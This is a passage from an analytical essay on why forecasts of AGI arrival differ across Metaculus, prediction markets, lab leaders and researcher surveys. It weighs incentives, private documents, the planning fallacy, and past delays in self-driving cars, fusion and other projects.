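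Metaculus forecasters earn their points when a question resolves, which for AGI could be decades away. The platform's scores are based on the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to the actual outcome. If she believes AGI will arrive in year *t* with probability *q*(*t*) but enters *p*(*t*), her expected score is the sum of *q*(*t*) × log *p*(*t*) over all years, which is highest when *p* equals *q*. She therefore does best by entering the probabilities she believes, if she doesn't mind when she gets her points.

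If she does mind waiting for her points, she does best by entering an earlier date than she believes. Suppose a point *t* years from now is worth δ^*t* points to her today, where δ is slightly less than one. She then maximises the sum of *q*(*t*) × δ^*t* × log *p*(*t*), and her best entry is proportional to *q*(*t*) × δ^*t*. This moves probability from distant years to nearer ones. For example, if she thinks the chance of AGI is the same every year until it arrives, and her true median is 20 years away, discounting points by 4% a year would lead her to enter a median of about nine years.

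Probably few people forecast this way. The points are worth little, and other users can see and criticise a silly forecast long before the question resolves. The same incentive existed in 2020, when Metaculus forecasters expected AGI in about 2070. The long wait for points more likely leads people who only want points to skip the question and leave it to those who find AGI interesting.

Prediction markets create the opposite bias, because traders who must tie up their money for years pay less for contracts on distant events. This can also prevent trading. A trader who gives AGI a 50% chance by the end of 2035, and could earn 4% a year elsewhere, should pay at most 35 cents for a contract that pays a dollar if AGI arrives by then. A sceptic who gives it 10% should pay at most 63 cents for one that pays a dollar if it doesn't. Together they offer 98 cents for a pair of contracts that costs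 a dollar to create, so they don't trade, although they disagree by 40 percentage points. People who expect AGI may also stay away because they think money will matter less afterwards, or that they won't be alive to collect it.

In early 2026, Metaculus and the markets both put AGI in the 2030s. If these incentives were strong, Metaculus should have given much earlier dates than the markets, so the incentives probably move the dates by a few years at most.

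### What an early date costs a lab

Lab leaders also have reasons to name late dates. The sooner a company says dangerous AI will arrive, the stronger the case for regulating AI now. If the company's AI does harm, the company will also find it difficult to argue in court that nobody could have foreseen the danger.

On 30 November 2026 the heads of two labs argued for restrictions on their own industry on the grounds that powerful AI was near. Amodei writes in his essay that developers need to slow down enough to get through the "most treacherous stretch of the journey" safely. He proposes a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing, and evaluators with almost the same access as employees. It would also make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes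 another passage, where Amodei says that obeying such a law should not protect companies from liability for harm.

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Labs would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the post doesn't specify where the first limit should be or who would enforce it.

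Lab leaders' warnings that AGI is both near and dangerous are some evidence against the idea that they invent early dates to attract investors, since an executive who only wanted to sell AGI would find it easier to say that it is near and safe. The strength of this evidence depends on how much the warnings hurt the companies.

OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost". Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, which Amodei calls very substantial because leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). But *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports that in the AI Futures Project's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two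 to three days, since Anthropic's other research continues. Anthropic's 14-day wait before using new models for capabilities research would have more effect, postponing full automation of AI research by about two weeks if the company kept to it throughout.

The proposed laws would cost the labs more, but they would also apply to their competitors. OpenAI argues for shared rules partly so that cautious labs don't fall behind. Amodei still considers a pause in AI development neither feasible nor desirable. In *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, Landymore (2026) mocks Altman for worrying about the speed of AI while running one of the companies best placed to slow it down.

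The accusation of hype is hard to disprove because critics can apply it to warnings as well as promises. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), Amodei says people accuse Anthropic of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture when it talks about risk. If every possible statement about AGI counts as hype, no statement can be evidence against the accusation. Evidence from private papers, former employees and contracts is more useful because it could contradict the accusation.

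### Private documents

If leaders lie by naming early dates in public, they should give later ones in private. The clearest private forecast in OpenAI's published emails is early. In July 2017 Ilya Sutskever, then a senior researcher there, wrote to Musk and Brockman that in as little as four years, labs would have enough computing power for "an actual chance of waking up to AGI", if they had the right algorithm. He thought finding that algorithm would take another two to four years of experiments. That puts AGI at about 2023 to 2025, if everything went as fast as he thought possible.

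Sutskever also used the email to ask for a cluster of 5,000 graphics processors, up from 600, and for more than twice as many staff. One of its two recipients, Musk, was a major donor. Although the email was private, it doesn't show what Sutskever would have said to someone with no money to give. He did admit that researchers were still missing several key ideas, which someone writing only to get funding might have left out.

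Musk's private forecast from February 2016 is less open to this objection because it concerned a competitor. He thought DeepMind's chance of creating a "deep mind" would probably pass 10% within two to three years, though perhaps not 50%. He added that it is far better to overestimate competitors than to underestimate them. This suggests another incentive to name an early date, because a leader who assumes competitors are close to AGI will be better prepared if they are, and can use the threat to hurry her staff.

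The documents contain two accounts of Musk's views in January 2018 that may conflict. Nadella heard that Musk thought OpenAI was close to AGI breakthroughs, while Musk was telling OpenAI's founders that they were on a path to certain failure unless they merged with Tesla. Musk may have believed both, since a lab can make a breakthrough and still lose to Google. Both accounts are indirect, because Nadella was repeating what he had heard and the summary of Musk's warning comes from OpenAI, Musk's opponent in court.

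Private papers can expose dishonesty. Fortune (2026) quotes notes from September 2017 in which Brockman asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" According to The Next Web's *Musk tried to settle the OpenAI case two days before trial*, his journal also called the nonprofit mission "a lie". The notes are good evidence that he wanted to be rich, but they don't include an AGI date that differs from his public one.

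No secret late date from any other lab leader has come to light either, but this is weak evidence that none exists. GeekWire describes the exhibits as a partial record that Musk's side selected to support his case. The case is about OpenAI's structure, so his lawyers had little reason to look for AGI forecasts.

Testimony under oath is another check on public claims. On 4 March 2026, Musk posted that Tesla would be one of the companies to make AGI. Electrek reports that less than eight weeks later, when a lawyer asked him in court whether Tesla had concrete plans to pursue AGI, he answered "No." He kept his early forecast, though, testifying that AI could be smarter than any human as soon as the following year (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). An oath constrains claims about plans more than it constrains forecasts, because it is much easier to prove that a plan doesn't exist than that someone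 doesn't believe a prediction.

### People who leave

Someone who leaves a lab loses much of the incentive to promote it. If that incentive was why she gave an early date for AGI, she would probably give a later one after leaving.

Daniel Kokotajlo gave an early date for AGI before he joined OpenAI, and his median stayed at 2027 for months after he left in 2024. During 2025 he pushed it back by about four years, but Eli Lifland, who had no lab job to leave, and Metaculus forecasters also moved their dates later. Kokotajlo was therefore probably responding to the same evidence as they were, not to his departure from OpenAI.

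Daniel Kokotajlo's case is good evidence that a person can sincerely hold an early date without being paid to. It is weaker evidence about chief executives, who have far more money and power at stake than he did. He also has a new incentive to name an early date, since he is now well known for "AI 2027". People who leave a lab because they are alarmed get more attention than people who leave because they have lost faith in AGI, so the public record of former employees probably overrepresents early dates. A survey of everyone who left a frontier lab in a given year would avoid that problem.

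### Spending and the AGI clause

A company that expects AGI soon should invest accordingly. OpenAI has committed to spend $250 billion on Microsoft's cloud, according to GeekWire, which is hard to explain if its leaders expect progress to stall. But a company that expected only a large market for chatbots and coding tools might also spend heavily, especially if investors carried much of the risk.

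A lab's leaders may expect AGI soon and still spend cautiously on computing power. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* discusses whether Anthropic is buying too little, given that its leader thinks a "country of geniuses in a data center" is a few years away. To see why a lab might hold back, suppose it must order its computing power two years ahead, and expects revenue of $200 billion if AGI arrives on time but $60 billion if it arrives a year late. An order for $150 billion would be very profitable in the first case and would bankrupt the lab in the second. Even if its leaders were 70% sure that AGI would arrive on time, they might sensibly order much less.

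Contracts can be more revealing, because both sides have to put a price on what they expect. For years, OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft included a clause under which Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI existed. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, follows its changes:

- In 2019 Microsoft became the preferred partner for selling OpenAI's "pre-AGI" technologies. The contract, which became an exhibit at the trial, defined AGI in almost the same words as OpenAI's charter, according to techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026).
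- A 2023 agreement reportedly counted AGI as achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits it owed its earliest investors, about $100 billion.
- From October 2025, an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel agreed or through 2030, whichever came first.
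- In April 2026 the companies dropped the clause. Under the new terms, which OpenAI (2026) published, OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a cap. Microsoft keeps a licence through 2032, but not an exclusive one.

OpenAI's decision to give up the clause is consistent with its leaders privately expecting AGI either early or late. If they expected it by 2028, the clause should have been valuable to them, since it could have freed the company from Microsoft years early. Giving it up therefore looks like a sign that they expected AGI later than they said. But in return OpenAI got benefits including the right to sell its products through any cloud provider. Sources' *OpenAI goes to court as AGI loses its meaning* argues that access to more computing power was clearly worth more to the company than the clause. A lab that expected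 AGI within two years might well agree, because it would need the computing power immediately, while the clause would help only if a panel accepted that AGI had arrived.

The clause is more useful for judging claims that AGI has already arrived. OpenAI stood to gain from declaring AGI while the clause was in force. Brockman made his claim in September 2026, five months after it ended, so he can't have been trying to escape the contract. He may still have wanted to promote GPT-6 Astra.

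### Executives with similar incentives

AI executives seem to have an incentive to say that their own method will succeed, which leads to early dates mainly among people who build large language models. The need for money does not by itself determine the date. Musk, Altman and Sutskever all run companies that depend on outside investors, and their dates run from 2026 to as late as 2045. Yann LeCun also has a start-up to finance, and he tells people that large language models are a dead end, which is a good pitch for a company that builds something else.

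Hassabis has less need to impress investors, because Google's profits fund his lab. For years his dates were later than those of most other lab leaders, which fits the hype argument. But during 2026 his estimate fell from 5–10 years to 2–3 years while his employer stayed the same, so something else must have changed his mind. Comparing executives also can't reveal an incentive that affects them all equally. If every leader's date were two years too early, the differences between their dates would stay the same.

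Incentives could account for up to four years of the gap between Metaculus and Musk. He has a strong financial motive, and his earlier forecasts have already failed. The gap between Metaculus and Hassabis or Amodei is at most about two or three years, and the two men could have produced it through selective emphasis, without lying. The 16-year gap between Metaculus and the researchers needs a different explanation, because Metaculus users have no company to promote and the researchers answered anonymously.

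## Optimism among builders of self-driving cars, fusion and other technologies

People tend to expect their own projects to finish on time even when they know that similar ones ran late. This bias, called the planning fallacy, can lead even a sincere executive with nothing to sell to name too early a date for AGI. If it affects lab leaders, their AGI dates should slip much as builders' dates for driverless cars and fusion power have.

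### The planning fallacy

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who named the planning fallacy in 1979, described two ways to forecast a project. A forecaster taking the inside view adds up how long each step of her plan should take. If she takes the outside view, she looks up how long similar projects took. Plans rarely leave time for illness, lawsuits or parts that don't fit, so the inside view usually gives the earlier date.

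In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), Buehler, Griffin and Ross asked 37 psychology students when they would hand in their theses. On average the students predicted 33.9 days and took 55.5, about 1.6 times as long. These averages leave out four students who hadn't finished two semesters later. Fewer than a third of the students finished by the date they had thought most likely. They also predicted when they would finish if everything went as badly as it possibly could, and only about half finished by then. The predictions were still informative, because students who expected to take longer usually did, with a correlation of 0.77 between predicted and actual times.

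The students had no investors to impress, and Buehler and colleagues point out that the planning fallacy doesn't depend on deceit. But in a later experiment, people who made their predictions anonymously showed no optimistic bias, so some of the bias may come from wanting to look good. This makes sincere optimism harder to separate from hype than the definitions suggest.

People also find it hard to learn from their own delays. Participants tended to blame past delays on unusual outside events, so they saw no reason to expect another. In a more recent study with 322 participants, people who knew they tended to finish late were just as optimistic in their predictions.

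Outsiders avoid this optimism but can be too pessimistic. In another of the 1994 experiments, students expected to finish a computer assignment in 5.5 days on average and took 6.8. Other students, who had read about them, expected them to take 8.5. Nearly half of these observers mentioned the student's past record, compared with 2.4% of the students doing the assignment. Yet the observers were no more accurate, since their predictions were 1.7 days too late on average and the students' own were 1.3 days too early. So even if lab leaders' AGI dates are too early, outsiders' dates could be too late.

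The economic geographer Bent Flyvbjerg has collected data on more than 16,000 large projects, only 8.5% of which kept to both budget and schedule. The average cost overrun was 120% for nuclear power plants and 1% for solar farms. Flyvbjerg thinks planners often give low estimates on purpose to win approval, so his figures reflect both sincere optimism and deliberate underestimation.

### Promises about self-driving cars

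Google co-founder Sergey Brin predicted in September 2012 that ordinary people would be able to experience self-driving cars within five years (eTeknix, *Robot Cars Will Fill the Roads Within 5 Years Says Google Co-Founder*). Three years later, Chris Urmson, who ran Google's self-driving car project, suggested that people might be able to buy one in about four years. According to Fortune (2015), most car executives thought a commercial self-driving car was at least a decade away. In Google's *Q&A with Chris Urmson, Head of the Self-Driving Car Project* (2015), Urmson said he wanted to make sure that his 11-year-old son didn't get a driver's license in four and a half years.

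The table compares these and other promises with what had happened by early December 2026. Google's project became Waymo in 2016.

| Who and when | Promise | Outcome | How late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brin, 2012 | Rides for ordinary people by 2017 | Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in Phoenix in October 2020 | 3 years |
| Urmson, July 2015 | His son needs no license in early 2020 | The same Phoenix service | 9 months, if one city counts |
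| Urmson, October 2015 | A car on sale in about 2019 | Nobody sells one that owners can use without supervision | 7 years so far |
| Musk, December 2015 | Complete autonomy in about two years | Tesla began taxi rides without a supervisor in Austin in January 2026 | 8 years, if one city counts |
| Ford, 2016 | Driverless cars in ride-hailing, at high volume, in 2021 | Ford's driverless partner, Argo AI, closed in 2022 | 5 years so far |
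| GM, 2017 | Robotaxis at scale in dense cities in 2019 | GM's subsidiary Cruise sold driverless rides from 2022, and GM closed it in 2024 | 7 years so far |
| Waymo, 2018 | Up to 20,000 Jaguar taxis by 2022 | About 4,000 to 4,500 vehicles in October 2026 | 4 years so far |
| Musk, April 2019 | More than a million robotaxis in 2020 | Tesla has about 1,300 | 6 years so far |
| Urmson, 2019 | A few hundred or a few thousand vehicles by 2024 | Waymo had about 700 in 2024 | On time |
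| Waymo, for 2026 | Double from five US cities to ten | 15 metropolitan areas by October | Early |

The current fleet sizes come from Herger's *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (2026) and Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*. Kothari adds that Waymo's cars had driven more than 200 million miles by August and that Tesla's 10 million may include miles driven with a human supervisor.

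The two promises that builders kept came after years of experience. By 2019, Urmson had left Google and founded Aurora, which develops self-driving software. Slashdot's *How Close Are We to Self-Driving Cars, Really?* quotes him predicting that driverless cars would be deployed on a small scale within five years but would take 30 to 50 years to be everywhere. Waymo's forecast for 2026 was that it would repeat what it had already done in five cities. Builders may be most optimistic about things they have never done, such as building AGI.

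The car executives' caution in 2015 looks justified in hindsight, but within about two years Ford had promised driverless taxis for 2021 and GM for 2019. Both companies seem to have believed their promises, since GM spent more than $10 billion on Cruise.

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who has founded several robot companies, published dated predictions in January 2018 and grades them every year. His *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) also reviews 20 predictions that major executives made around 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and in his judgement none of those had come true.

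### Musk's receding deadline

From October 2015 to July 2025, Musk's target date for full autonomy moved almost ten months later for each year that passed. This estimate comes from a straight line through 11 of his statements, which has a slope of about 0.8. A slope of zero would mean that a builder kept to the same date, and a slope of one would mean that the goal was always the same number of years away.

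A forecast date that keeps receding doesn't prove that the forecaster is biased. Suppose she believes a breakthrough has a 20% chance of arriving each year, which puts her median date 3.1 years away. If a year passes without a breakthrough and she learns nothing else, her median date is still 3.1 years away. Her date therefore moves back one year for every year that passes without a breakthrough, even if her 20% estimate is exactly right.

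The number of missed deadlines is stronger evidence of optimism. Between June 2016 and October 2024, Musk set at least seven self-driving deadlines covering separate periods, and Tesla missed them all. If Tesla had a 50% chance of meeting each one, it would miss all seven about once in 128 times. With an 80% chance, it would do so about once in 78,000. Musk often sounded surer than that. In February 2019, he said he was certain that Tesla would have full self-driving that year.

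It is hard to tell whether Elon Musk believed his predictions about self-driving cars. In July 2023 he admitted that he had been wrong before and might be wrong again, but still predicted better-than-human driving by the end of the year. This fits the planning fallacy, but someone trying to sell cars could have said the same thing. In 2024 a judge dismissed an investors' lawsuit over his self-driving timelines, accepting Tesla's argument that the timelines were vague corporate optimism, without settling whether he was sincere.

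### What counts as driverless

Waymo's cars still rely on people. Brooks (2026), in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, describes remote staff who can tell a car to ignore a dark traffic light or turn left instead of right, and gig workers who close doors that passengers leave open. Companies don't publish how often remote staff step in, but Brooks mentions a common belief that they do so every few miles. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, so many cars sent requests for help at dark traffic lights that stopped Waymos blocked intersections.

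Brooks thinks this falls short of what everyone was promising in 2017. By his standard, Brin's promise is nine years overdue rather than three years late. If "self-driving" means a private car that can go anywhere, every builder who gave a date has missed it. Tesla may deliver its Cybercab, which has no steering wheel, to private buyers by the end of 2026, but Dow (2026) reports in *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel* that they won't be able to use it. If Urmson's 2019 estimate is right, driverless cars won't be everywhere until between 2049 and 2069.

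AGI forecasts could turn out the same way. A lab leader who predicts AGI in 2029 might be roughly right about AI that does most office work with occasional help, but decades too early about AI that does every job without help.

The sceptics have made mistakes too. In 2018 Brooks predicted that no major US city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. San Francisco had something that looked and felt like one in 2024, although he doesn't accept that it is truly driverless. In January 2026 he wrote that Tesla was not on track to offer a real service, and that taxis without a steering wheel were years away. Eight months later, Tesla began selling rides in Austin in the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel. By November it was running taxis without a supervisor on board in eight metropolitan areas, though in most of them it covers only a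 small part.

In mid-2026 he also expected Waymo to reach ten cities by the end of the year. It had reached 14 by September, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026).

### Fusion power

Fusion has a longer record of missed dates. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha told a United Nations conference that people would learn to release fusion energy in a controlled way within two decades. No fusion plant supplies electricity to a grid yet.

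In 2006, the members of ITER, the international experimental fusion reactor under construction in France, expected it to produce its first plasma in 2016. In 2016, they expected first plasma in 2025. Under the schedule announced in 2024, research operations begin in 2034. The planned start therefore moved back 18 years in 18 years, although the new plan starts with a more complete machine than the old one did.

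Private companies have also missed their target dates for fusion. In 2014 the defence company Lockheed Martin said it could build a prototype compact reactor within five years, but it had dropped the project by 2021. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, one of the best-funded start-ups, originally planned that by 2025 it would get more energy out of its test reactor's plasma than it put in. By 2025 it had moved that target to 2027.

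The Fusion Industry Association surveys companies every year, so its results can show whether the industry's predicted date is receding. In October 2021, most companies expected fusion to supply electricity to the grid in the 2030s (Banks, 2021, *Fusion industry predicts electricity generation by the 2030s*). The Fusion Industry Association (2024) published an industry timeline with pilot plants operating in the early 2030s and commercial fusion in the mid-2030s. RTO Insider's *Companies Say Fusion will be Online by 2035* reported that almost half of about 45 companies expected to deliver power between 2031 and 2035.

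Later surveys gave similar results. Over half of 53 companies expected to supply the grid in the early 2030s, and only three expected to do so sooner (Jones, *Fusion energy expected in early 2030s indicates survey*, 2025). World Nuclear News' *Access to funding remains a major issue for fusion, says industry report* reports that 84% expected grid electricity before the end of the 2030s. In 2026, about 70% of fusion companies expected a plant to deliver commercial electricity by the 2030s (Physics World, *Private investment in fusion firms jumps by $4.5bn*, 2026), and 28 companies expected to start their first pilot plants between 2030 and 2035 (SolarQuarter, 2026).

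In the Fusion Industry Association's *2025 Global Fusion Industry Report*, the association's chief executive writes that fusion is no longer a dream that people keep deferring to "20 years from now". The surveys partly support him, because the answer has stayed in the 2030s for five years. But a company could move its date from 2031 to 2038 without leaving that decade. The drop from 84% to 70% may be an early sign that dates are slipping, or it may come from the word "commercial" and from new companies joining the survey.

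In 2021 a committee of independent experts at the US National Academies recommended that the country aim to have a fusion pilot plant producing electricity between 2035 and 2040. This wasn't a forecast, but it suggests that the committee thought a date about five years after the companies' was achievable. None of these dates has arrived, so nobody can say yet who was too optimistic.

### Projects that beat their forecasts

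The Human Genome Project began in 1990 with a plan to finish in 15 years, and its leaders declared it complete in April 2003, two years early. They had left out about 8% of the genome, mostly repetitive stretches that the machines of the time could not read. By a stricter definition of completion, the work took 32 years instead of 13, because other scientists did not publish the missing parts until 2022.

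With solar power, official outside projections were too low. In 2009 the International Energy Agency, which advises governments on energy, projected 244 gigawatts of solar capacity worldwide by 2030. The world passed that in 2016, 14 years early. The agency presented its numbers as scenarios based on government policies, not as forecasts, but its projections stayed too low for years afterwards.

Brooks says he also didn't foresee how quickly SpaceX would increase launches of its Falcon 9 rocket. It had flown 46 times when he wrote his 2018 predictions and 582 times by January 2026. But Starship, the larger rocket that SpaceX was developing over the same period, had not reached orbit by January 2026.

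Making solar panels and launching Falcon 9s both involve doing nearly the same thing over and over, unlike building ITER. Each repetition gives the builders a chance to fix mistakes and cut costs. Flyvbjerg explains solar farms' small overruns the same way.

People are also more likely to remember failed forecasts like Musk's million robotaxis than ones that came true on time, so a list of famous technology predictions will make builders look worse at forecasting than they are. Brooks's 20 executive predictions avoid part of this problem because he collected them before anyone knew how they would turn out. But he chose them to illustrate the hype at a time when it was unusually strong. The fusion surveys are a fairer sample because they include every company that replies, but it's too early to know whether the companies' forecasts were right.

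### Have AI leaders' dates receded?

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, was also optimistic about his own field. In 1965 he wrote that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

The table compares an early statement by each of today's leaders with a later one. Hassabis's first date comes from his later recollection that in 2010 DeepMind's founders planned a 20-year project. A negative rate means the predicted date moved closer.

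| Who | Earlier statement | Later statement | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman | May 2023: AI beyond experts in most fields, conceivably by 2033 | September 2025: AI beyond human intelligence by 2030 | −1.3 |
| Hassabis | 2010: about 2030 | October 2026: late 2028 to late 2029 | −0.1 |
| Legg | About 2000: late 2020s | October 2023: 50% by 2028 | about 0 |
| Musk | July 2020: by mid-2025 | April 2026: perhaps as soon as 2027 | 0.3 |
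| Amodei | October 2024: 2026 at the earliest | January 2026: 2027 at the earliest | 0.8 |
| Sutskever | July 2017: 2023 at the earliest | November 2025: 2030 at the earliest | 0.8 |

These leaders' dates for AGI have not moved in a common pattern. Legg has kept essentially the same date for more than 20 years, Altman's has moved closer, and Sutskever's has receded about as fast as Musk's date for self-driving cars. Hassabis's date receded by one year per year while his answer stayed at five to ten years, then moved closer during 2026. Musk's date for AGI stayed at 2025 from 2020 until 2024, and since then it has stayed about one to two years away. These rates are rough because the leaders did not always describe the same milestone, and other pairs of statements would give different results.

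The rates for Amodei and Sutskever are less informative than they seem, because an earliest possible date has to move later as time passes. In January 2026, for example, hardly anyone could still have given 2025 as the earliest date for AGI.

Critics have accused Amodei of moving his date in a less obvious way. In August 2023 he said that in two or three years, an AI might seem like a generally well-educated person to someone who talked to it for an hour. In February 2025 he said that a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027, again about two years away. To the critics, this looked like Musk's habit of moving his dates for self-driving cars. His defenders replied that talking like an educated person is much easier than doing original science. They seem to be right, since language models could hold that kind of conversation by 2025, about when he had predicted.

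Lab leaders' short-range forecasts have done worse. AI Forecast Ledger had graded five predictions by September 2026, and four had failed. Three of these came from lab leaders and were due in 2025. Musk predicted AI smarter than any human, Altman predicted that AI agents would join the workforce, and Amodei predicted that AI would write 90% of code. The fourth was Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 claim, made while he worked at Google, that AI would outperform radiologists within five years and that people should stop training radiologists. The number of radiologists in the US grew by 17% between 2014 and 2023. The one correct prediction came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who doesn't run an AI company and who said AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

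Five predictions are a small sample, and the site picks the "loudest" ones, which are probably bolder than average. Some verdicts also depend on which milestone is used. In October 2025 Amodei said that AI was already writing 90% of the code at Anthropic and at some companies Anthropic works with. By that standard, his forecast was at most a month or two late.

The planning fallacy also implies that people should be more optimistic about their own projects than about other people's. A lab leader should then expect her own company to reach AGI early and its competitors to take longer. The limited evidence doesn't fit this well. In 2016 Musk privately estimated that DeepMind, a competitor, might be close to a breakthrough, and Hassabis and Amodei usually give a date for AGI from any lab. But the planning fallacy should apply in full to Altman's goal of an automated AI researcher by March 2028,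 because that is a company plan.

The Fusion Industry Association asks companies when the first fusion plant will supply the grid and when their own plant will. An interviewer could ask lab leaders the same two questions about AGI. If the leaders are all subject to the planning fallacy, most should expect their own company to be among the first.

AI researchers also build AI, but their 2016 forecasts for narrow milestones were about right on average, so building AI doesn't in itself make people's forecasts too early. They may have avoided the planning fallacy because few of those milestones were their own projects.

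### How far to correct AGI dates

Yudkowsky's essay *Planning Fallacy* recommends asking how long similar projects took and accepting the answer, even if it "sounds hideously long". He limits this advice to projects that broadly resemble a known group of earlier ones, and it isn't clear which group AGI belongs to.

In some ways, AI development is more like solar power than fusion. A lab trains and releases several models a year and can test a new one within days, while a fusion company may have to spend years building a reactor before it learns whether the design works. Labs also sell software over the internet, so they don't need a factory or a permit for each city. Because labs test models so often, their leaders' forecasts for the next model should be fairly good.

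But software projects can also run far over budget. In Flyvbjerg's data, IT projects cost an average of 73% more than planned. Most come reasonably close to their budgets, but 18% exceed them by more than half, and those cost an average of more than five times the planned amount. These figures measure cost, but large overruns usually come with long delays.

Self-driving is mostly a software problem, and its builders could test new versions quickly. They got most of the driving right early, then spent years on rare situations because a mistake on the road can kill someone. An AI system that writes code or drafts contracts can make mistakes and still be useful, so companies can deploy it much earlier. But if AGI has to do every job as reliably as a person, its builders may face a similarly long list of rare cases.

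The table gives a rough idea of how long AGI would take if it were delayed in the same proportion as several earlier projects. It multiplies 2.5 years, the midpoint of Hassabis's October answer, by each project's delay.

| Project | Actual time compared with forecast | Hassabis's date after the same correction |
|---|---|---|
| Human Genome Project | 0.9 times | Early 2029 |
| Student theses | 1.6 times | Late 2030 |
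| Brin's driverless rides | 1.6 times | Late 2030 |
| ITER, on its current schedule | 2.8 times | Late 2033 |

Applying the correction from student theses to lab leaders' forecasts gives almost exactly the mid-2026 Metaculus date of November 2030. The close match is a coincidence, but it shows that an ordinary amount of optimism is enough to explain the whole gap between lab leaders and Metaculus.

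The researchers' date is much harder to reach by allowing for such delays. For AGI to arrive in 2047, Hassabis's 2.5 years would have to become about 20, eight times as long. ITER's delay is proportionally much smaller. Only some of Musk's shortest promises have slipped by that factor, such as his February 2019 promise of full self-driving within the year. The planning fallacy also doesn't explain why Metaculus users' date is 16 years earlier than the researchers', because Metaculus users aren't building AGI.

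## How fast each group changes its mind

Researchers may also give later dates than Metaculus because their answers are older. People still quote the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), while Metaculus users have kept updating their forecast. Researchers may also be slow to change their minds, in which case even a new survey would give later dates than Metaculus.

### The age of the survey

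Grace and colleagues report that the Metaculus median moved from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025. Respondents to their own October 2023 survey gave a date of 2047 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI).

| Year | Latest ESPAI date for HLMI | Metaculus date | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2047 | 2039 | 8 years |
| 2025 | 2047 | 2031 | 16 years |

On these figures, half of the 16-year gap appeared after the researchers had answered, because Metaculus users then changed their forecast by eight years and nobody published a newer date for the researchers.

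Probably less than half of the gap opened after the survey. Epoch AI recorded the same Metaculus date of 2039 in October 2022, a year before the survey, so the 2023 figure may already have been out of date. If the Metaculus date had moved to 2034 by October 2023, for example, the gap was 13 years at the time of the survey and grew by only three years afterward. The calculation also assumes that researchers would have changed their dates as much as Metaculus users did if surveyed again.

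AI Impacts surveyed researchers again in December 2024, and the results are now out. The title of *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* also describes advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", which suggests a date before 2047, but the announcement doesn't give one. If the new HLMI date were 2039, the gap with Metaculus in early 2025 would shrink back to eight years.

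Experts on LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, gave a median AGI date in the 2050s when they were surveyed in April and May 2026. The Metaculus forecast shortly afterward was November 2030, so old data can't explain LEAP's later date.

### Six years of standing still

ESPAI's date for HLMI was 2061 in 2016 and 2060 in 2022. A 2019 survey of machine-learning researchers by Zhang and colleagues also gave 2060, though the exact match is partly luck, because the 2019 team reworded many questions, including the definition of HLMI (AI Impacts, *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2022). OpenAI released GPT-2 and GPT-3 between 2016 and 2022, but the researchers' date hardly changed.

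Between early August 2022, when one survey closed, and the next survey in October 2023, AI researchers' forecast for AGI moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047. OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the two surveys, in November 2022 and March 2023. The forecast for full automation of labor (FAOL) moved even more, from 2164 to 2116, after moving later between 2016 and 2022, from 2136 to 2164.

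The fall in the HLMI date looks like a real change of opinion. Even the wording that produces later dates gave a wait of 34 years in 2023, shorter than the 37 years from both wordings combined in 2022. AI Impacts also added four publication venues to its survey in 2023, but they made almost no difference to the date.

It is less clear how many individuals changed their minds, because ESPAI mostly surveys different people each time. Only 45 of about 740 respondents in 2022 had also answered in 2016, according to Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly*. Over six years, the survey's forecasts could get earlier without anyone changing their mind, if young researchers who expect HLMI soon replaced older ones who don't. Such turnover can't have happened on a large scale in the 14 months between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, so most of the fall between them probably came from people revising their views.

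Researchers revised their views of the distant future much more than of the next few years. Across the 32 narrower tasks that appeared in both surveys, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song, the average date moved one year earlier, though the dates for eleven tasks moved later. The year by which researchers gave HLMI a 10% chance moved from 2029 to 2027. Dates only a few years away have less room to move, but ChatGPT still seems to have changed researchers' general sense of how close human-level AI was more than their opinion about any particular task.

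### Milestones that AI had already reached

Forecasters sometimes joke that human-level AI is always about 30 years away. Alexander calls this Platt's Law, after Charles Platt, and checked whether ESPAI's respondents followed it. Between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, the predicted date for the median milestone moved three years later. Every date would have moved six years later if respondents had always named the same waiting time, and none would have moved if they had always named the same calendar year.

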